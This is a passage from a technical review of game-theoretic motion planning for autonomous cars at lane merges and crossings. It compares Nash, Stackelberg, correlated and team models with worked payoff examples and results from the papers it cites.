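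ALGAMES instead combines the condition that no driver can gain from a small change of plan with the equations of motion and the collision constraint, then solves them all together using a version of Newton's method. It took an average of 38 milliseconds to compute a five-second plan for a two-car ramp merge, compared with 104 for the method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues. With four cars it was slower, at 860 milliseconds compared with 705.

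Le Cleac'h and colleagues also tried to merge a simulated car into a line of three others from 100 starting positions. A planner that assumed constant speeds had to wait for all three to pass in 85% of runs. ALGAMES merged between them in 96%. No people took part, so the result is only weak evidence about whether human drivers would have made room.

### What the drivers see during the encounter

ALGAMES computes open-loop strategies, in which each driver fixes a whole sequence of inputs at the start and doesn't adjust it as the cars move. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compute feedback strategies, in which each input depends on where the cars are at that moment. A feedback driver keeps watching the other cars but doesn't know the rules their drivers are following.

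Drivers plan differently under open-loop and feedback strategies even when nothing unexpected happens. In the earlier invented example, $a$ is how sharply the merging car moves across and $b$ is how hard the lane driver brakes. Suppose the merging car moves first and the lane driver brakes half a second later. With open-loop strategies, the merging driver treats the braking as fixed and chooses $a=1$, and the lane driver chooses $b=0.5$. With feedback strategies, the lane driver sees how sharply the car has moved across and brakes by $a/2$. The merging driver anticipates this and chooses $a=1.5$.

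That is the same answer as in the Stackelberg model, even though at each step the drivers choose without seeing each other's current input. The merging driver can still influence the encounter as a whole because the lane driver can see the result of an earlier move.

Frequent replanning only partly makes up for this. In a simulated merge, Le Cleac'h and colleagues updated the plan 69 times a second on average, so the car could react almost as soon as another car braked. But each new open-loop plan is still computed as if the other car's plan were fixed, so the merging car never moves across to make the driver already in the lane brake.

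### The merge has three equilibria

The merge table has two pure equilibria, in which each driver picks a definite action, and a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver chooses at random with particular probabilities.

A driver will choose at random only if going and yielding have the same expected payoff. Let $q$ be the probability that the lane car goes. The merging driver expects $-10q+4(1-q)$ from going and $q$ from yielding. These are equal when $q=4/15$. If $p$ is the probability that the merging car goes, the lane driver expects $-10p+3(1-p)$ from going and $p$ from yielding. These are equal when $p=3/14$.

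| Outcome in the mixed equilibrium | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both go and crash | 5.7% |
| Merging car goes first | 15.7% |
| Lane car goes first | 21.0% |
| Both wait | 57.6% |

On average, the merging driver gets about 0.27 and the lane driver about 0.21. Each driver would do better in either pure equilibrium, since even the one they like less gives them 1. Changing the crash payoff from −10 to −100 would reduce crashes to about 0.1% of encounters, but both drivers would then wait in about 93% of them.

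This is implausible as a description of merging, since traffic would hardly move. The probabilities are more useful as thresholds. The merging driver should go only if the chance that the lane driver also goes is below 4/15 (about 27%), and the lane driver should go only if the chance that the merging driver goes is below 3/14 (about 21%). Lin and Tian use probability similarly when they recommend mixed strategies for merging without radio contact, because the automated car has to estimate how the human is likely to react. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* similarly gives each car a probability of yielding in its two-car table.

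In that 2025 model, the automated car plays the game only with the cars next to it in the queue, so the payoff table covers only two players.

A pure equilibrium can be very unattractive if there is even a small chance that the other player will deviate from it. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) illustrates this with an automated car approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The best equilibrium for the car is the one in which it keeps its speed and they wait. If they cross anyway, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family, so keeping speed is a poor choice even when they are unlikely to cross. Slowing down a little while they wait would be natural, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because a car that was certain they would wait would have no reason to slow. It becomes a solution under the different kind of equilibrium that the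 paper proposes, in which each player guards against some deviation by the other.

### Why would both drivers expect the same equilibrium?

In the standard simultaneous-move model, neither driver has an announced plan to respond to, so the model assumes that both drivers know both rewards and expect the same equilibrium. Le Cleac'h and colleagues describe a Nash equilibrium as a way for players to coordinate without communicating, but add that this coordination is ambiguous when there are several equilibria. If each driver expects to go first, they crash, as they would in a Stackelberg model if both acted as the leader.

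The equilibrium conditions don't explain how the drivers come to share an expectation. One possible source is convention. Where drivers customarily take turns at a merge, a merging driver whose turn it is expects the lane driver to yield, and the lane driver expects the merging car to go. The custom doesn't change either driver's reward, but it lasts because following it is the best response to someone who follows it. It can also survive some rule-breaking. With the payoffs in the merge table, a merging driver whose turn it is should still go if up to about a quarter of lane drivers ignore the custom.

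Traffic rules can also help drivers settle on the same outcome. In Li and colleagues' junction model, right of way determines who leads. In a simultaneous-move model, both drivers would instead use it to work out which equilibrium to expect. A rule helps less when drivers interpret it differently or cannot tell who arrived first.

The cars' positions and speeds can also determine which equilibrium the drivers reach. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) tested this with one-tenth-scale cars at a crossing. Their Nash controller takes a limited set of accelerations for each car, predicts 1.5 seconds ahead and picks the combination that minimises a single function. The function is the sum of each car's own costs for effort and for departing from its desired speed, plus the shared collision cost, counted once. If only one car changes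 its action, the function changes by exactly as much as that car's own cost, so the combination with the lowest value is a Nash equilibrium. When there are several equilibria, minimising the function also selects one of them.

When the cars started from rest in symmetrical positions, neither had a reason to go first, so both yielded and stayed stopped. When one started 1.0 metre from the crossing and the other 1.2 metres, the difference was enough to settle which went first. The controller needed at most about 0.13 milliseconds per decision in these two tests, so slow computing did not cause the standstill.

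Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested what happens when two cars begin with conflicting expectations. Each simulated car ran its own copy of ALGAMES in a ramp merge, and the researchers gave the copies very different starting guesses. In about a third of 100 runs, the cars initially planned for different equilibria. In one of these runs, each car planned to let the other go first, but the conflict disappeared within 0.2 seconds. Soon the cars' plans were mismatched in only 2 of the 100 runs.

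The cars settle on the same equilibrium partly because the other may become physically impossible as they move, requiring more braking than a car can manage or a path that leaves the road. The solver also tends to find the equilibrium nearest its starting guess, which keeps a replanning car from switching back and forth. This helps when the cars agree but can also preserve a disagreement. In the failed runs, each car usually stuck to its own equilibrium. The experiment is encouraging, but both cars used the same software. A human driver may have different rewards and may not be looking for an equilibrium at all.

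### Coordinating through an outside signal

A signal from outside the game can also create a shared expectation. Suppose a light that both drivers can see shows which car should go first, at random and with equal probability. If it signals the merging car to go, the lane driver expects that car to go and does best by yielding. The merging driver expects the lane car to yield and does best by going. The same reasoning applies when the light signals the lane car to go, so neither driver gains by disobeying.

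This is a correlated equilibrium. A device draws a pair of recommended actions from probabilities that both drivers know, and tells each driver their own part. The recommendations form an equilibrium if obeying is always at least as good as doing something else, given what the recommendation reveals about the other driver's:

$$\sum_{s_{-i}}\pi(s_i,s_{-i})\big[u_i(s_i,s_{-i})-u_i(s_i',s_{-i})\big]\ge 0$$

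for each driver $i$, each recommended action $s_i$ and each alternative $s_i'$, where $\pi$ is the probability of each pair of recommendations.

With a fair light, the merging driver gets 4 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2.5. The lane driver gets 1 or 3, an average of 2. In the mixed equilibrium, the merging driver averages about 0.27 and the lane driver about 0.21. Both cases involve chance, but the light links the drivers' choices, so they never crash or both wait.

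The light can favour one driver more often than the other. If it favours the merging car with probability $w$, the average payoffs are $(1+3w,\ 3-2w)$, and obeying is still best for both drivers at any value of $w$. The equilibrium condition again does not determine how to divide the benefit, so whoever sets the light has to decide. Drivers can also disobey the light. A merging driver with a green light does better to wait if they think there is more than a 27% chance that the lane driver has missed the red one.

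### Inferring which equilibrium the other driver has in mind

Most merges have no traffic light to coordinate the drivers. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020), a robot instead works out from people's movements which equilibrium they are following. The robot knows everyone's rewards, so it only has to infer the equilibrium. The researchers assume that the humans have already agreed on one through subtle cues that a robot would find hard to read. They also mention cultural preferences, such as which side to pass on, that the robot's model may leave out.

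Before moving, the robot samples many different starting guesses and solves the game from each one. This gives it a collection of candidate equilibria, each with a weight. At every time step, it updates each candidate to allow for the latest positions, predicts where everyone should be, and multiplies the candidate's weight by the probability of what it actually observed:

$$w_k\leftarrow w_k\,p(x\mid\hat x_k),$$

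where $\hat x_k$ is the prediction under candidate $k$ and $x$ is the observation. Candidates that turn out to be the same equilibrium have their weights combined. The robot then follows its own part of the candidate with the highest weight.

Suppose the lane car in the merge is exactly where the "merging car first" equilibrium predicts and 0.3 metres from where "lane car first" predicts. Peters and colleagues model deviations with a normal distribution with variance 0.1, which makes this observation about 1.6 times as likely under "merging car first". Starting from even odds, three such observations, 0.1 seconds apart, raise the probability of that equilibrium to about 79%.

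The researchers tested the method on simulated agents crossing an open space, each trying to reach a goal without colliding. With two agents, they found two kinds of equilibrium, one for each passing order. With three, they found eight kinds, one for each of the six possible passing orders and two in which all the agents circle, either clockwise or anticlockwise.

In 100 simulations with three agents, inferring the equilibrium made predictions of their paths more accurate, particularly in the middle of the ten-second forecast, where the agents resolve their conflicts. When the robot also acted on its inference, all three agents did better on their own objectives, including the two simulated humans, because a robot that follows the wrong equilibrium also gets in other people's way.

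The researchers compared their method with a robot that picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it, which is a weak baseline. The simulated humans also followed equilibria of the same game that the robot was solving, so the results show that the inference works when the model is correct. The researchers had not yet tested it with people. The method can't identify an equilibrium that none of its starting guesses leads to, and it slows down with more agents. With three agents it ran in real time after the first step, but with five a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average.

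Following the most likely equilibrium also ignores how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the merging car estimates a 51% chance that the lane driver will yield. "Merging car first" is then the more likely equilibrium, so the car goes first, with an expected payoff of −2.86, compared with 0.49 for yielding. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that planning with only the most likely equilibrium is a limitation and suggest using the other candidates as well.

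### Keeping several outcomes open

Later papers address how to find the equilibria and how to plan for more than one of them. *MultiNash-PF* (2024) searches for several equilibria by sampling many possible trajectories and concentrating on the promising ones. It groups similar trajectories, averages each group and uses each average as a starting guess for a conventional optimiser.

*Contingency planning* then lets a car prepare for several outcomes without choosing between them immediately. The car computes a separate plan for each possibility, but requires all the plans to begin with the same inputs:

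$$\max\ \sum_k b_k\,R_M(x^0,\mathbf{u}_M^k,\mathbf{u}_L^k)\qquad\text{with } u_M^{k,t}\text{ the same for all } k \text{ when } t<t_b.$$

Here $b_k$ is the probability of possibility $k$, and $t_b$ is the branching time, when the car expects to know which possibility is real. In the merge, the shared part might keep the merging car level with the gap for a second, and then the car can move across or drop back.

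If the lane driver is equally likely to go or yield, the merging driver's expected payoff is −3 for going immediately and 0.5 for yielding. If the merging driver can first find out what the lane driver will do, the expected payoff rises to 2.5, because the merging driver can go when the lane driver yields and yield when the lane driver goes. Waiting to find out is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces the payoff by less than 2.

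*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a lane-merging planner by Zhang, Han and Grammatico that uses contingency planning to handle multiple equilibria. The planner finds the equilibria of a payoff table, treats each one as a branch, and plans a trajectory that prepares for all of them.

In contingency games, which Peters and another group of colleagues introduced in 2024, the branches usually represent different intentions, and therefore different rewards, rather than different equilibria of one game. For example, a lane driver who is in a hurry and one who isn't would be two branches. Each branch could still have more than one equilibrium, so knowing the driver's intention would not necessarily settle who goes first. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) shows that some of these games are easier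 to solve because they also reduce to optimising a single function, as in Kataria and colleagues' controller.

The branching time is hard to choose. The car plans to act on information it won't yet have if the time is too early, and drives more cautiously than it needs to if the time is too late. The original contingency games use one branching time for everybody, although a nearby driver may reveal their intentions well before a distant one. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) allows a different time for each agent. In 100 simulated encounters between three agents, this raised the success rate from 66% to 94%. The average planning time fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds, partly because the solver works on the branches in parallel.

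This depends on the other driver revealing something before the branching time. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) assumes that after that time, the car is certain of the others' intentions. The uncertainty in Lechardoy and colleagues' model is also one-sided, since the other agents are certain of the planning car's goals and so have no reason to wait. If the lane driver were equally unsure and also waited to see what the merging car would do, neither would learn much from the other's behaviour, and both could reach the branching time still undecided.

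## Why is it criticised to treat the cars as a team that coordinates instantly?

A team model removes the question of which equilibrium the drivers will reach. It gives both cars one objective and looks for the pair of plans that serves it best, as though one driver were steering both. The objective is usually a weighted sum of the two drivers' rewards:

$$(\mathbf{u}_M^*,\mathbf{u}_L^*)=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_M,\,\mathbf{u}_L}\ \alpha R_M(x^0,\mathbf{u}_M,\mathbf{u}_L)+(1-\alpha)R_L(x^0,\mathbf{u}_M,\mathbf{u}_L).$$

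The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the merging driver's reward counts. The planner maximises over both cars' inputs at once, so it sets each driver's response to the other instead of predicting it. Dragan calls the version with a single common reward the perfect collaboration model, in which the robot plans as if it could control the person as well as itself.

Treating the cars as a team makes the problem much easier. Engineers can reuse methods for planning a single vehicle's path, and there is usually only one answer. With equal weights, the merging car goes first in the merge table, because that order has a total of 5 and the other has 4. With other weights, the outcome is worth $1+3\alpha$ if the merging car goes first and $3-2\alpha$ if the lane car does. The lane car goes first if $\alpha$ is below 0.4, and the two orders tie only at 0.4.

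*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues, 2018) presents a planner of this kind for a double merge, in which an automated car and a human-driven car in adjacent lanes must swap lanes before the road ends. Each car can accelerate, brake, hold its speed, or steer left or right, which makes 25 combinations per step. Looking six seconds ahead in one-second steps gives $25^6$, or about 244 million, possible sequences. The planner discards most of them unexplored and usually finishes within 0.2 seconds. It then carries out the first action planned for its own car. The actions planned for the human are only a prediction, which the human never receives.

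### Predicting everyone's path together

Roboticists developed a similar idea for robots that move through crowds. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies the "freezing robot" problem, in which a planner in a complex enough crowd judges every path forward to be unsafe and stops. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) attributes the problem to predicting each person separately, which makes the planner's uncertainty about where people will be grow so large that the robot can't move efficiently.

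Interacting Gaussian processes predict the robot's path and the people's paths together. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole paths, with an average path and a spread around it. For a robot's path $f_A$ and a pedestrian's path $f_B$, the joint distribution is

$$p(f_A,f_B)\ \propto\ \psi(f_A,f_B)\,p(f_A)\,p(f_B).$$

The terms $p(f_A)$ and $p(f_B)$ describe where each would probably go if the other were absent, given its movements so far. The term $\psi$ is close to 0 if the paths bring them to the same place at the same time, and close to 1 if the paths stay well apart. The planner finds the most probable pair of paths, moves the robot one step along its path, and repeats the calculation with new observations.

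This formula contains no rewards, but the most probable pair of paths maximises $\log p(f_A)+\log p(f_B)+\log\psi(f_A,f_B)$. This sum is a team objective, with one term for each agent's preferred path and a shared term for avoiding a collision.

The spread of each distribution determines who gives way. In the earlier example, two cars need one more metre between them. If the lane car's path has a quarter of the merging car's variance, the lane car moves 0.2 metres and the merging car 0.8, the same result as if the lane car's driver disliked swerving four times as much. Trautman interprets the spread as flexibility, or willingness to compromise. But a wide spread can also mean that the planner has seen too little of a driver to know what they will do, and it would be risky to expect that driver to make room.

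Trautman reports that planners with independent predictions did about three times worse on safety than joint planners at densities of 0.1 to 0.7 people per square metre. This is good evidence for joint prediction among pedestrians, but they can stop or sidestep almost immediately, which cars at motorway speed can't do. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) raises a different objection, that a hand-written $\psi$ may not produce paths like those people take. Its model learns how people react to one another from recorded pedestrian movements.

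### Planning by radio

Connected vehicles can exchange plans instead of predicting them. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* lists several methods, some of which use consensus ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers). In a typical version, each car works out its own part of the plan and keeps a copy of the quantities it shares with the others. The cars compare copies and replan, with a growing penalty for disagreement, until the copies match. In another method, a roadside computer decides the merging order, and each vehicle plans its own trajectory to fit.

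These systems come closest to justifying the team model because the cars can communicate to agree on a plan. According to the survey, however, the evidence for them is still limited to particular scenarios.

### Potential games are not team models

Some planners, including Kataria and colleagues' controller, carry out a single optimisation over all the cars' actions without assuming that the drivers share an aim. Game theorists call the function they optimise a potential function, $\Phi$. If only driver $i$ changes action, then

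$$\Phi(s_i',s_{-i})-\Phi(s_i,s_{-i})=u_i(s_i',s_{-i})-u_i(s_i,s_{-i}).$$

The maximum of $\Phi$ is therefore a Nash equilibrium. *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization* (2026) gives the same result for whole trajectories, where the equilibrium is open-loop. The planner then does not have to solve a separate but connected problem for every driver, and *Potential iLQR* (2021) gives this as the reason for using potential games in trajectory planning.

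Not every game has a potential function, so *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2022) designs the cars' costs to ensure that one exists. *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (2026) gives a simple way to do this. Each car's cost has a part that depends only on its own actions, such as keeping to a desired speed, and a part for each other car that is the same for both members of the pair, such as a collision penalty. The potential counts each shared penalty once, whereas the sum of the cars' costs counts it twice. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends this approach to cars that learn how to drive over many steps.

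The merge table almost meets the exact definition. An approximate potential for it assigns 3.75 to "merging car first", 3.25 to "lane car first", 0 to both cars waiting and −7.5 to a crash. When one driver switches action, the change in the potential is within 0.25 of the change in that driver's reward. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses approximate potentials of this kind to find approximate equilibria.

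Here the potential and the team total are both highest when the merging car goes first, but they can peak at different outcomes. Suppose the merging car throws up spray whenever it moves across, which lowers the lane driver's payoff by 2. If the merging car goes first, the lane driver now gets −1 instead of 1, and the total falls from 5 to 3. A team would let the lane car go first, for a total of 4. The potential is still highest when the merging car goes first. It doesn't change, because the lane driver gets sprayed whether they go or yield, and the spray doesn't affect the merging driver's payoff. A potential function tracks what each driver can gain by changing their own action, so it leaves out harm that a driver causes to someone else but doesn't feel.

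The same calculation can therefore describe either a team that coordinates or two self-interested drivers. The interacting Gaussian process formula has the form of a potential, so its highest point is also an equilibrium between two self-interested agents, each balancing a preferred path against the risk of collision.

But a potential function does not explain how two drivers come to expect the same outcome. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026) points out that if the potential reaches its maximum at more than one point, the game has several equilibria. Even with a single maximum, there can be another equilibrium where the potential is lower, as there is in the merge. Kataria and colleagues' controller applies only its own car's actions from the solution, so the other driver still has to choose the matching actions.

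### Conflicting interests

Dragan's objection is the most direct. An automated car shares its passenger's objective, but other drivers have their own destinations, and their aims sometimes compete with the car's.

In the merge, the team's plan is at least a Nash equilibrium, but in other situations drivers would have reason to abandon it. Suppose the lane driver could move to an outer lane, which would lower their own reward by 1 and raise the merging driver's by 3. A team would make the move because it raises the total reward by 2, but a driver who cared only about their own reward would not.

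Qin, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management*, similarly object that most traffic management schemes expect individual vehicles to wait for the benefit of the whole without compensation. They also warn that self-interested players may misreport private information. If the cars in the merge shared their rewards by radio, a lane driver who would gain 3 by going first could report a gain of 5. A planner that believed the report would calculate a total of 6 if the lane car went first and 5 if it didn't. It would send the lane car first, and the driver would get 3 instead of 1 by exaggerating.

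Drivers can care about each other without becoming a team. In *Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow* (2023), each driver maximises a mixture of both rewards,

$$U_i=\cos\theta\,R_i+\sin\theta\,R_j,$$

where $\theta$ measures how much driver $i$ cares about driver $j$. At 0° the driver is selfish, and at 45° the driver values both rewards equally. Each car still optimises its own $U_i$, and the planner searches for a Nash equilibrium.

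### Reaching agreement

If both drivers are at 45°, they have the same objective, and it ranks the outcomes exactly as the equally weighted team model does. The merge still has two equilibria. Suppose both drivers expect the lane car to go first, for a total of 4. They would both prefer the other order, which gives 5, but they can reach it only by changing together. If the merging driver alone changes to going, they crash, and if the lane driver alone changes to yielding, both wait.

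The team model therefore assumes, separately, that the drivers want the same thing and that they have already agreed how to get it. The second assumption makes coordination instant, whereas real agreement requires a message, a convention or time to watch what the other driver does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists communication as a skill that automated cars will need. It asks whether one company's car could communicate well enough with another's to drive safely in a close convoy, and whether drivers could make credible commitments.

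Exchanging messages takes time. Two cars moving at 30 metres per second each travel 30 metres for every second they take to agree on a plan, and the best plan may change in that time. Some of the systems in the MAEAD survey therefore allow for delay when cars share their positions and intentions.

### Different estimates of the same objective

Two drivers who both want the highest total payoff, and who each know that the other does too, can still crash if they disagree about what that total is.

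The merging driver gains 4 from going first, but the lane car's planner estimates the gain at only 2, perhaps because it hasn't detected that the merging lane is about to end. It computes a total of $2+1=3$ for "merging car first" and $1+3=4$ for "lane car first", so the lane car goes. The merging car uses the correct values, computes totals of 5 and 4, and also goes. Although both cars follow the team model without error, they collide, and each gets −10.

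The lane car's mistake doesn't have to be that large, because the car goes whenever it estimates the merging driver's gain at less than 3. The opposite error makes both cars wait. If the merging car estimates the lane driver's gain at 5 instead of 3, it compares 5 with 6 and yields, while the lane car, using the correct numbers, also yields.

Cars can also weight the two rewards differently. Suppose both cars run a planner like that of Bansal and colleagues, in which $\alpha$ is the weight on a car's *own* reward. At $\alpha=0.5$ they maximise the same total. At $\alpha=0.8$, the merging car scores "merging car first" at 3.4 and "lane car first" at 1.4, while the lane car scores them at 1.6 and 2.6. Both cars therefore go and can crash, even though their planners are identical, because each gives more weight to its own reward. In general, both cars go if $\alpha$ is above 0.6, and both yield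 if it is below 0.4.

*Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2017) acknowledges this difficulty. Its planner looks for a globally optimal solution without radio contact, although every road user has a different view of what is optimal. In game theory terms, the team model requires common knowledge of the objective, meaning that each driver knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. *Towards a Systematic Computational Framework for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision-Making at Micro Level* (2020) calls common knowledge dubious once human drivers and automated cars share the road. Its argument concerns traffic games in general, but a team model depends even more heavily on common knowledge because it cannot allow for a partner who computes a different plan. In the simultaneous-move game, the merging driver could hold back if the chance of the lane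 driver going was above about 27%. A team planner assigns no such probability to the lane car's action, because it has chosen that action itself.

### Counting on help that never comes

Expecting other cars to cooperate can be very useful when they do. In *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), a simulated car that expected others to hold their speed had to brake hard to let another vehicle pass, and almost stopped in a merging scenario. When it expected them to cooperate, the cars drove more efficiently. The comparison is qualitative, though, and it shows the benefit of cooperation more than the harm of wrongly expecting it.

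Bansal and colleagues' study with people comes closer to measuring that cost. Twenty-one participants watched the road from above and steered with a keyboard, while the automated car used its indicator to show which lane it wanted. The researchers varied $\alpha$, the weight on the automated car's reward, and recorded how often each car failed to reach its lane before the road ended:

| Weight on automated car's reward | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
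|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human failed | 15.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Automated car failed | 52.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

The automated car did better at 0.6 than at 1, even on its own goal. Bansal and colleagues explain that at 1, the planner models the human as actively working for the automated car's goal, so it relies on help that the human doesn't give and has to keep changing its plan. At 0, the planner optimises only for the human's goal and gives no weight to which lane its own car ends up in. The car steered back and forth, and participants rated it the least considerate of all.

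The differences between the middle columns are small. The researchers recorded 325 trials, about 54 for each weight, so the gap between 2.1% and 6.7% comes from only a few trials. Human drivers did merge significantly faster at 0.6 than at 1. The task also suits a team planner better than an ordinary merge does, because each car wants to leave the lane that the other wants to enter.

Bansal and colleagues argue that in this task, a weight of 1 gives the same plan as the leader–follower planner of Sadigh and colleagues, because the automated car's reward depends only on its own progress and on avoiding a crash. In the merge table, both methods send the merging car first for a payoff of 4. But the leader–follower planner predicts that the lane driver will yield out of self-interest, while the team planner would assign the lane car any action that helped, even one its driver had no reason to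 take.

Fisac and colleagues' simulated collision, described earlier, resulted from a similar mistake. They criticise the model in which the human is a pure follower, but their criticism also applies to a team planner, because both planners assume the human will cooperate with the plan.

### What supporters can reply

Drivers do share one important aim, which is not to crash. In the merge table, a driver who turns either equilibrium into a collision loses 11, far more than the 2 or 3 that depends on who goes first. Siebinga and colleagues also treat safety as a joint aim. A team model may therefore be a reasonable approximation when the drivers mainly need to avoid each other and neither cares much who goes first. It is less suitable for a busy merge, where the order is the main source of conflict.

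The criticism about agreement is much weaker for connected vehicles, because a roadside computer can announce one merging order to everyone. The cars would still need a reason to report their rewards honestly and to accept an order that puts them at a disadvantage, such as compensation for waiting or a mandatory rule.

The main reply to this criticism is that cars without radio can replan. Dragan gives three reasons why people leave the team's plan: they have a different reward, they don't know that the robot shares theirs, or they don't optimise perfectly. She argues that the model can still be useful if the robot recomputes the joint plan from wherever the person has gone. In an online study, 234 participants worked with a robot avatar to visit a set of targets as quickly as possible. One version of the robot kept to its original plan, and another recomputed the best joint plan each time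 the person reached a target. The pairs finished significantly faster when the robot replanned, and participants preferred that version, especially at first.

The participants and the robot in that study actually shared a goal, so replanning only had to correct for people choosing a different route, not for conflicting interests. A wrong guess caused a delay of a few seconds.

A car that replans takes account of the other car's new position, but it doesn't necessarily detect that it has misjudged the other driver's reward. The lane car that assumes a gain of 2 may detect the merging car starting to move across, recompute, and conclude again that the merging car should drop back. It can keep reaching this conclusion until the merging car is too far across to drop back, and by then there may be little room left to brake. To recover earlier, the lane car would have to treat the unexpected movement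 as evidence about the other driver. As a step in this direction, Bansal and colleagues suggest estimating $\alpha$ during each encounter instead of fixing it in advance.

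## How much does the order of moves change the predicted actions?

In the merge table, the order of moves only determines which of the two equilibria the drivers reach. When drivers choose how hard to brake instead of whether to go, the order can also lead them to actions that are not an equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game.

Suppose two cars are approaching each other on a narrow road and need to leave a gap of 3 between them. Car 1 brakes by $a$ and car 2 by $b$, so the gap falls short by $r=3-a-b$. Both drivers dislike braking and both dislike the shortfall, which gives the costs

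$$C_1=a^2+r^2,\qquad C_2=b^2+r^2.$$

In a simultaneous-move game, car 1 treats $b$ as fixed. Braking slightly more raises its cost at a rate of $2a$ but also reduces the shortfall, which lowers its cost at a rate of $2r$, so car 1 brakes until $a=r$. Car 2 brakes until $b=r$ for the same reason. Then $r=3-2r$, so the shortfall is 1, each car brakes by 1, and each has a cost of 2.

If car 1 leads, car 2 still brakes until $b=r$, which now means $b=(3-a)/2$. The shortfall is also $(3-a)/2$, so car 1's cost becomes

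$$C_1=a^2+\left(\frac{3-a}{2}\right)^2.$$

This is lowest at $a=0.6$. Car 2 responds with $b=1.2$, and the costs are 1.8 for car 1 and 2.88 for car 2.

The leader brakes less because the follower makes up part of the difference. Each unit of braking by car 1 makes car 2 brake half a unit less, so the gap widens by only half a unit. At $a=1$, a little extra braking still adds to car 1's penalty at a rate of 2 but now reduces it at a rate of only 1, so car 1 eases off until the two rates are equal, at 1.2, when $a=0.6$. Here the leader gets the follower to brake more by braking less itself, whereas in the earlier invented example the leading car got the human to brake harder by moving across more sharply than it otherwise would.

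Drivers acting as a team would minimise the sum of their two costs, taking into account how braking benefits both of them. Each car would brake by 1.2 and have a cost of 1.8. The table also includes the two cases in which the drivers disagree about who leads.

| Order of moves | $a$ | $b$ | Shortfall | Car 1's cost | Car 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Car 1 leads | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.88 |
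| Team plan | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Both act as leader | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Both act as follower | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Leading lowers car 1's cost by only 0.2 and raises car 2's by 0.88. If both drivers act as followers, they do as well as a team, but the match is exact only because of the numbers in this example.

The Stackelberg prediction also requires the leader, car 1, to keep to its choice of braking by 0.6. Once car 2 has braked by 1.2, car 1 could lower its cost from 1.8 to 1.62 if it braked by 0.9 instead. If car 2 expected this change, it would have no reason to treat 0.6 as fixed.

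The size of the difference depends on the rewards. If the shortfall counts ten times as much, each car brakes by about 1.43 in the simultaneous-move game. If car 1 moves first, it brakes by only 0.23 and car 2 brakes by 2.52. The more both drivers need the gap, the more of the braking the leader can leave to the follower.

### When the two games give the same answer

If the gap becomes an absolute requirement, the leader doesn't brake and the follower brakes by the full 3. Le Cleac'h and colleagues describe this result for open-loop Stackelberg games in which each car's cost depends only on its own motion. The leader ignores the collision constraint and the follower has to adapt. They consider the leader too aggressive and the follower too passive, and report more natural behaviour from Nash equilibria.

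But this outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, since car 2 cannot brake by less than 3 and car 1 has no reason to start braking. A shared constraint creates a range of equilibria, and this one is at one end. The equal-penalty solver of Le Cleac'h and colleagues would instead have each car brake by 1.5. At least in this example, the predictions differ because of how the solver selects an equilibrium.

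Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing*, prove a related result for two race cars. Each car chooses from a finite set of paths and earns a reward for its progress along the track, with penalties for leaving the track or colliding. The car in front at the start is the leader. They show that the Stackelberg and Nash solutions coincide under three conditions:

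- The cars affect each other's rewards only through the collision penalty.
- The leader's fastest path leaves the follower a way to avoid a collision.
- If there are several Nash equilibria, both drivers follow a rule that selects the one best for the leader.

In one of Liniger and Lygeros's examples, the car in front gets 0.88 by going straight and 0.83 by going left. The car behind gets 0.86 by going straight and 0.81 by going left. If both go straight, they collide and each gets −1 instead. In each of the two Nash equilibria, one car goes straight and the other goes left. The Stackelberg solution is the equilibrium in which the front car goes straight. Liniger and Lygeros call the rule that selects it a "rule of the road".

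The proof would also apply outside racing, for example to cars that wanted to save fuel, as long as each car's fuel use depended only on its own driving. It doesn't apply to the braking example, because a small change in one driver's braking changes the other's cost even when nobody crashes.

More generally, in smooth problems like the braking example, the leader's condition for an optimum is the same as in the simultaneous-move game if the influence term in the leader's gradient is zero. The term is zero when the follower's action doesn't affect the leader's reward, or when the follower would act the same way whatever the leader did.

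### Blocking an overtake

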